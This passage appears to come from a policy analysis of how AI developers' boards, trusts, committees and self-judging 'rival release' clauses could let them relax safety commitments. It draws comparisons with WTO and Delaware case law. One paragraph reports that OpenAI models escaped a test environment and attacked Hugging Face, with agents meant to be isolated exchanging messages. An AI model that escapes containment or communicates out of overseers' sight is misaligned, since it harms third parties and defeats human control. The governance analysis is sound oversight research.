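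OpenAI can also take a rival's release into account without invoking the clause. When it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses by reviewing rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. It doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously. Nor does it specifically promise to announce that a rival's conduct decided the outcome, though it does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. A company that wanted to avoid the embarrassment of invoking the clause could perhaps reach the same result by finding that its existing safeguards were sufficient.

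### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

The group can't stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, and may renew the members' one-year terms. The leadership can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board, which is above the chief executive, can reverse decisions, and one of its committees can review them.

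The advice, the decision and any reversal therefore all take place inside the company. The advice still has some value because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so a chief executive who overruled the group would at least leave a record of having done so. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

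### Whether OpenAI has changed the clause

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no clause on rivals, and it states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless the company adds measures that sufficiently reduce them. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so this promise is less strict than it sounds. For details of who approves a deployment, the document refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) described in its announcement as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document did not repeal the older one's clause on rivals, and OpenAI has not explained how that clause fits with the newer promise.

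Pressure to revise the older text grew in August. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework but did not mention rivals' releases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further, describing a rewrite of "the whole thing". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework when it classed the model as Critical on 1 September, so the clause was in force when OpenAI first had a model at the level where using the clause would matter most.

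OpenAI's handling of Astra supports both sides of the argument about self-judgement. The company declared a possible threshold crossing based on preliminary results, then paused some training and accepted what it called great cost and delay. A company determined to read its tests favourably would have waited. But for a Critical hacking capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and let some other training and evaluation continue. Whether this met the requirement depends on whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI also decided for itself.

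### Anthropic's competitor commitments

Anthropic's policy treats rivals differently from OpenAI's, which sets a duty and describes when the company may relax it. Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July, contains no general duty to pause but describes when one would arise.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it can do so. Anthropic also promises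 a significant effort to match any single safety measure that is clearly better than Anthropic's own and no more burdensome to adopt, but it does not necessarily promise to delay for this.

Anthropic does not define "clear evidence" or "strong evidence", or say whether one is more demanding than the other. Both terms sound rigorous, as does OpenAI's "rigorously confirm", but they have the opposite effect when the facts are unclear. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards if it can't establish what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't establish the facts. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. An executive who wanted to avoid a delay would therefore only need to remain unconvinced.

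The conditions also leave a large gap. Neither duty to delay applies if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model, because Anthropic is then not alone in the lead and not all its competitors are safe. If four competitors had highly capable models, and each independently had a 70% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four could would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they could. The gap follows from Anthropic's view that pausing alone does little good, but it means that the commitments are least likely to apply in a reckless industry.

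They also apply to few models. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It could do so by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by helping to roughly double the pace of AI progress. A model that helped people make biological weapons but did not cross this threshold would not trigger a duty to delay. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

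The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions, and the officer interprets the policy. The board and the LTBT's veto over a Risk Report depends on whether a marginal-risk argument played "a major role". The policy doesn't assign anyone in particular to decide whether it did, so that decision presumably falls to the officer.

Anthropic doesn't present this as ideal. It writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. In April 2026 it also added a note that it may pause even where none of the competitor commitments apply, so the appendix sets only a minimum.

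### Google DeepMind's condition

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer than either. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others, what evidence the company would need or whether the company would announce a decision to hold back. Almost any decision would be consistent with such an open condition, so it would be hard to accuse the company of abusing it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced a third version of the framework that September, and the company updated it in April 2026, so the February 2025 wording is more useful as an example of such a condition than as a guide to what Google DeepMind would do today.

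### How international tribunals have treated self-judging clauses

States have argued for decades about a similar problem. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty at the centre of world trade law, limits tariffs and other barriers. But Article XXI lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

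A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first ruled on the clause in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it considered the restrictions necessary for its security and that the panel had no power to review that claim. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that a panel couldn't review such a claim.

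The panel disagreed and divided the clause into parts. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, because the list of permitted circumstances would be pointless if each state could decide when they existed. An emergency meant something like armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or heightened tension or crisis, not an ordinary political or economic dispute. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met this standard since 2014, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict.

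The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided that it did so in good faith. A state must describe those interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and it must explain more when the emergency is further from war. It may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. The panel also checked that the restrictions were not implausible as a way to protect the interests Russia had named. Russia alone could decide whether the restrictions were necessary, and it won the case.

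Later panels used the same method with different results. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, under an identically worded exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency and that keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve the country's security. But it saw no plausible connection between that security and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that rebroadcast beIN's programmes. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' claim that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese. They found that the situations were not grave enough to count as emergencies.

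The United States rejected those rulings. It maintained that the words "which it considers" cover the whole clause, so a panel can only note that a state has invoked it. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, partly because the United States had blocked appointments. The appeals kept the rulings from taking effect.

The International Court of Justice dealt with good faith more directly in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Djibouti had asked for the French investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse such a request if it considered that complying was likely to harm its essential interests. France refused because the file contained intelligence material. The court held that France had very wide discretion but still had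 to use it in good faith, and it accepted that the treaty allowed the French investigating judge's reason for refusing.

France lost on a smaller point because it had never properly given Djibouti its reasons for refusing, as the treaty required for any refusal. The court observed that giving reasons lets a state show that it refused in good faith. Djibouti still didn't get the file, and the court's only remedy was to declare that France had broken this duty.

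### Whether good-faith review could work for AI commitments

A tribunal that used the method of *Russia – Traffic in Transit* would decide for itself whether a rival had really released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It would ask the developer to name the danger or public benefit that justified releasing early, and to show a plausible connection between that reason and the early release. It would let the developer decide how far to lower its safeguards. If a developer presented lost sales as a safety concern, that would be an example of what the panel in that case called relabelling.

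The trade cases suggest that this test would be lenient wherever it relied on good faith alone. The United States lost on whether an emergency existed, which the panels decided for themselves. The Saudi measure failed the plausibility test only because the mismatch with its supposed purpose was glaring. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its clause should therefore define as much of the condition as it can in objective terms, such as a named test that the rival's model has to pass.

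A deeper problem with a good-faith standard is that it catches only pretexts, while people with a stake in a decision usually misjudge it honestly. The students in the motorcycle experiment believed their estimates of a fair settlement, and a chief executive who sincerely overrated a rival's model would pass a good-faith test. To correct for bias, a reviewer would have to ask whether the decision was reasonable, which means judging the excuse rather than the developer's honesty.

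No tribunal enforces these commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed in these policies to let an outsider rule on their excuses for abandoning a commitment, and critics can't make them hand over evidence. Even states that joined a court-like system by treaty have ignored its rulings when the subject mattered enough to them.

Part of the method can still work without a tribunal. In *Djibouti v. France*, France's failure to give reasons was the easiest breach to establish because the court did not need to second-guess its view of its own interests. Similarly, a journalist can notice as easily as a judge when a developer invokes a clause without publishing its reasons. OpenAI already promises a public acknowledgement and information to validate its comparison, although it doesn't specify who will receive the information or when. Anthropic promises that if it relies partly on a marginal-risk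 argument when industry-wide risk is high, its Risk Report will compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision.

Employees, unlike outsiders, could check those reasons against the confidential file. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 staff, accepts anonymous reports of possible violations and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Employees might notice, for example, that managers had chosen the release date before anyone tested the rival's model. They could report a bad excuse but would have no power to overrule it.

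### The ten-day case

Suppose the developer in the ten-day case has a clause like OpenAI's. Its staff can test the capabilities of the rival's public model in a few days, but confirming that the model lacks comparable safeguards is harder. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes training a model to refuse, monitoring users and restricting access to trusted people. Staff can try to get past a rival's refusals from outside, but they can't easily see whether the rival is watching for misuse and banning the people responsible. They might need more than ten days to "rigorously confirm" that the rival does no monitoring, and the person who wants to release the model decides how much rigour is enough.

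The remaining conditions would hardly slow the developer down. Its interim safeguard makes it more protective than the rival, which has none. It can publish an acknowledgement and some test results on the day of release. The decision then depends on whether a second, partly protected model would meaningfully increase the overall risk. An honest chief executive who believed the marginal-risk argument would decide that it wouldn't, and would release the model on the tenth day. The clause would allow something more cautious, such as a release to vetted customers, but wouldn't require anyone to consider it.

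Anthropic's competitor commitments would not excuse the developer, because they only create duties. They wouldn't require it to wait either, because those duties don't arise when a rival lacks safeguards. If the developer had described the promised safeguard in a Risk Report, Anthropic's policy would let it depart from that description if it tracked and reported the change, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but it expressly distinguishes these from temporary changes, and the safeguard would be only fifty days late. If a marginal-risk argument played a major role, it would still need approval from the board and the LTBT.

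A self-judging clause leaves the decision to the developer that made the promise, which is the least independent arbiter possible. The Safety Advisory Group reduces this problem slightly by putting another opinion on the record.

A self-judging clause scores well on expertise about the developer's own model, but less well on expertise about a rival's. Even the developer's knowledge of its own model depends on how it staffs the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports a dispute over whether, in July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The *Financial Times* reported that it had, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, so it is hard for them to check whether the company still has the inside knowledge that is supposed to be the main advantage of self-judging.

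A self-judging clause scores best on speed and very poorly on resistance to capture. The arbiter already shares the interests of the company it judges, so a rival or a government would not need to win it over. The advisers are also easy to influence, since the executive they advise appoints them and can decline to renew their terms. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, including changes to its own powers, but there too it can only recommend.

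## Company boards and their safety committees

A board of directors can overrule or replace a chief executive who wants to use a rival's release as an excuse to abandon a safety commitment. Most directors have other careers, so they are less invested in the launch date than the staff who chose it. But they still run the company, and the law gives them a lot of freedom to decide whether it keeps its promises.

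### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own.

Judges seldom second-guess how directors carry out these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the court will uphold almost any decision that has a rational purpose, even one that turned out badly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost this protection because they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive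 and without reading the agreement. Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for such carelessness.

Directors who delayed a model for two months to keep a safety commitment could say that breaking it would damage customers' trust and invite lawsuits. If they released the model instead, they could say that waiting would reduce the company's market share. A court would probably uphold either decision, as long as the directors had read the relevant information and had no personal stake in the outcome.

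Directors also have a duty to monitor, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose staff had made illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious legal violations to them, or if they knowingly ignore the one they have. Plaintiffs rarely win, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one such case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, proceed. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak traced to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, and its minutes recorded no discussion of those reports.

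The duty to monitor mainly concerns breaches of the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen its losses on subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring illegality. Breaking a voluntary safety commitment would ordinarily be a business risk too. California has partly changed this with a law known as SB 53. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that, under this law, a developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Directors who knowingly approved such a breach would be approving something illegal, and the business judgment rule would not protect them. They could still amend the framework, so a board that wants to escape a promise has a reason to do that first.

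### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they distrusted him, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

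The difference matters most when a board has no commercial reason to be careful. In everyday decisions, an ordinary board can usually find one. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's founders had adopted to preserve its community-minded culture, because they had not shown that it served stockholders' interests. A public benefit corporation's board can keep a promise even if doing so will never be profitable.

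Delaware law seldom requires a board to keep a safety commitment. The statute treats directors as having properly balanced profit and public benefit if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Many people of sound judgement would approve releasing a model after a rival had released a similar one. Directors also owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, so those people can't sue them for neglecting it. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell whom Ortutay interviewed, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

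OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in October 2025. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity.

| Type of company | What directors weigh | Can they keep a costly safety commitment? | Must they keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The company's and stockholders' interests | Yes, if they can connect it to the company's value | Rarely |
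| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders' returns, the public purpose and people affected | Yes, even at stockholders' expense | Rarely |
| OpenAI, on safety and security | Only the mission | Yes, and lost profit is no reason to drop it | Only if they think the mission requires it |

In the ten-day case, OpenAI's rule excludes the argument that the developer would lose customers, but not the argument that it would lose influence to a less careful company. A director could sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead. A director could even argue that lost sales would harm the mission, since revenue pays for safety research. A director who openly put profit first would therefore break the rule, and the rule might make the discussion more disciplined, but it wouldn't settle whether the marginal-risk argument was right.

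### OpenAI's power to halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it restructured. They agreed not to object, subject to conditions. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee made up of directors. A separate Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, advises the chief executive.

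According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same halting power. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), called the arrangement unusual and expected the committee to play a "pretty active role".

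The committee had this power before the memorandum. When it started in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI (2024) listed Sam Altman, the chief executive, among its members. After an overhaul that September, Altman was no longer a member and the committee could delay releases. OpenAI (2025) told governments in February 2025 that the committee could hold a model back until safety concerns were resolved. The memorandum mainly makes that authority harder to remove, because the foundation has to warn California before materially changing it and the two sides can end the agreement only by mutual written consent.

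The scope of the committee's approval right is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a safety and security decision. The right probably covers the release of a dangerous model, but it may not cover a change to the promise that would have prevented the release. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents material updates to the committee "for oversight", which suggests the committee reviews them without voting. The older *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause on rivals' releases, predates the memorandum and doesn't mention the halting power. If the committee can block a release but not a rewrite of the safety framework, OpenAI could change the framework so that releasing the model no longer broke a promise, though the committee could still block the release.

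### Who sits on the committee

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The Decoder lists the other members after the 2024 overhaul as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee's remit is broad for four people with other jobs. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried, that it runs from catastrophic risks to the effects of chatbots on mental health.

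Under the memorandum, the chair can't be a director of the company. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives everything its directors receive. For almost a year after the restructuring, he was the only foundation director who wasn't also on the company's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, argued that this overlap undermined the foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors, because the foundation's directors would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

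The memorandum required a second foundation-only director within a year. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit in the field and evaluated models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and become a non-voting observer on the company's board. He stayed on as a government adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

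Christiano looks like an unusually independent choice. He has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). But nine of the foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. If the committee's earlier members have all stayed, so do three of its five members.

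That majority could matter a good deal. To use invented figures, suppose it takes three votes to stop a release, and that a foundation-only director would vote against a bad excuse 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a director who also serves on the company's board. If they all voted independently, the mixed committee would stop 62% of bad excuses, while five foundation-only directors would stop 94%. Real directors influence one another, though, so Christiano might persuade the others or be persuaded by them.

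Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial links to the company or its market. One was D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. These ties don't show that any director has voted out of self-interest. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether a relationship could compromise the judgement of one of its own members.

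### What the committee has done with its power

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information had delayed a release. He also said the company had not pushed back. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

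Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has been able to slow the company down, but it's less clear that it could stop a release that management badly wanted. Nobody has said publicly which models it delayed, for how long or why, and a company may accept a short delay without complaint when its own staff share the concern. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the best-known delay, that of GPT-6.1 Astra, to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and no public record shows that the committee was responsible for it.

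*OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review marking the first anniversary of the restructuring, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and called Christiano's appointment the bare minimum. It also accused the company of dissolving its Preparedness team just before a serious security incident. OpenAI denies this, and the timing is also doubtful, since the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the dissolution after the incident.

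Not For Private Gain's review from September, shortly before Christiano joined, is more useful because it covers each condition separately. The coalition had opposed the restructuring, but it classed the halting power as "compliant" based on Kolter's testimony. It was most worried about staffing, because it found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although the memorandum obliges the company to provide staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs.

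OpenAI argues that the structure works and is improving. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the foundation credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance and said it wanted directors "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring at the trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The question was about research, so he may not have been thinking of oversight. Still, the foundation is supposed to check the company's safety decisions, which it can hardly do well if it leaves all the expertise to the company.

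### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had already tried to use a much greater power. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair. The four were D'Angelo, the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him because the nonprofit's board controlled the business and owed no duty to investors.

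By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

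One explanation is that a board's formal power has little effect when the company's main asset is its staff and a rich partner will hire them. The directors controlled the nonprofit and could have kept their seats, but they might have been left governing an almost empty company. If this explanation is complete, no committee of directors can enforce a decision that staff and investors find intolerable.

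Many people instead blamed how the directors handled the dismissal. The board hadn't prepared employees or Microsoft for it and gave almost no evidence for it in public, even though Sutskever had compiled a memo of about fifty pages for his fellow directors. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. They also stood to lose money, because the dismissal put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board might have kept more support if it had published its reasons, though people with a lot of money at stake might not have been persuaded.

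The directors may also have been wrong. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner disputed that safety was irrelevant, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Piedmont Exedra reported that testimony to jurors in the 2026 trial, from one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

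These explanations are compatible, and one episode can't show how much each contributed. It does show that staff and an investor can reverse a board's decision within five days when they think the company's survival is at stake. Stopping a release would affect them much less, since the company would lose some weeks of sales but keep its chief executive, and few employees would resign over that. But if a chief executive defied the committee, the directors' last resort would be to dismiss him, and the 2023 dismissal was reversed. The directors now have some help that the earlier board lacked, because California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court.

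### How bad news reaches directors

A board can't judge an excuse for abandoning a safety commitment if nobody tells the board about it. The Blue Bell directors had full authority over the company's factories, but contamination reports reached managers and not the board. Directors of an AI developer similarly depend on executives for information, and those executives may be the people asking for an exception.

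Anthropic has tried to give staff another route to the board. Version 2.2 of its policy let them report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. If a report concerned the officer's conduct, it had to go to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised protection from retaliation to people who made reports. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had fallen short of its policy in several ways, including by finishing one set of tests three days late.

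This arrangement is better than having no channel and should alert directors to a clear breach, but it works less well for a doubtful excuse. The officer decides which cases are substantial, and he and the chief executive also make the release decisions that staff are most likely to complain about. A report about an exception he had approved should bypass him, but a report about the chief executive alone might not. More fundamentally, the channel is for reporting noncompliance. If executives use an exception written into the policy, or persuade the board to amend the policy, they have complied with it, so an employee who thinks their reasons are poor has no violation to report.

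Kolter's right to see whatever OpenAI's directors see doesn't help if management hasn't told the directors about a problem or hasn't understood it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's account, the warning signs went back to May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after a server crash, and took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack.

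Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard any of this at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. Even with a perfect reporting system, the directors would have received the staff's mistaken view that the tests could continue, and they would have needed people of their own to question it.

### The ten-day case

Suppose the developer in the ten-day case has a committee like OpenAI's. Its five directors can meet by video within a day or two. They can read the original promise, question the head of safety and ask for tests of the rival's model. If they doubt that the interim safeguard is good enough, they can limit the release to vetted customers or stop it until the outside test is done.

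If the committee's members can't agree, they block a release that needs their approval, but they don't stop it if the committee only has the power to halt releases. California's memorandum mentions both an approval right and a halting power, and the unpublished contract presumably determines how the two work together. The committee can also gain time by requesting information, as Kolter says it has, although a management team in a hurry will present each request as another day lost to the rival.

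The committee is more independent than the chief executive, because its members must set profit aside and two of them, Kolter and Christiano, have no seat on the company's board. Its independence is still limited, because Kolter and Christiano govern the same enterprise and the other members probably owe duties to both boards. An ordinary company board, with no foundation above it and no rule to consider only the mission, would be less independent.

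Kolter and Christiano know enough to challenge a technical argument, which few company directors could do. But they work part-time and would rely on the developer's staff for most of the evidence about its model and the rival's. In ten days they could find gaps in management's case more easily than build their own.

A safety committee's clearest advantage over an outside reviewer, who might need a month, is speed. The committee can hear confidential evidence without negotiating access and reconvene at short notice if new results arrive.

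A committee like this is harder to capture than advisers whom the chief executive appoints, but most of the people who choose its members are directors of the company it oversees. They could replace a stubborn member with a more agreeable one, or give the committee no staff. The memorandum requires that the attorneys general get advance notice if the foundation materially changes the committee's authority, but not if the committee's members change.

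## Trusts that choose directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's directors largely choose their own overseers, whereas at Anthropic a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses most of the directors. The trustees can block a few safety decisions themselves, but most of their influence depends on whom they put on the board.

### How the trust works

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. The LTBT, a purpose trust under Delaware law, instead holds property to advance a purpose. Anthropic announced it in 2023 and gave it the company's own purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit.

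Humanity can't sue, so someone else has to be able to enforce the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an account that John Morley, a law professor who helped design the trust, wrote with colleagues. They wrote that the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. They did not mention members of the public whom an unsafe model might harm.

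The trust owns one share of a special class, Class T. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the share pays nothing and never expires. Its holder elects a majority of the directors, a power Anthropic phased in over several years. The trust has had the right to fill four of the seven seats since February 2026, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

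Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. They must be financially disinterested, which rules out owning Anthropic stock. Anthropic's 2023 announcement doesn't mention their pay, which would give the company some influence over them if it could raise or cut it.

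### Who the trustees and directors are

In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair. The others were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month.

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Some trustees don't stay long. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but Lichtenberg's October list of trustees doesn't include him.

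The trust had filled three of its four board seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The fourth trust seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

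That vacancy left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three others. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Razavi and the Amodeis, voting together, could have won a vote that every trust-elected director opposed. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, but they had not done so after five months.

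Even with the seat filled, the trust's majority depends on one director whom it can't always choose alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision, and employees then settle it by a vote. The trust can fill its other three seats on the seven-member board without anyone's consent.

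Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally bars executives of listed companies from such committees, but it exempts companies with a controlling stockholder. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board.

### What the trustees can decide

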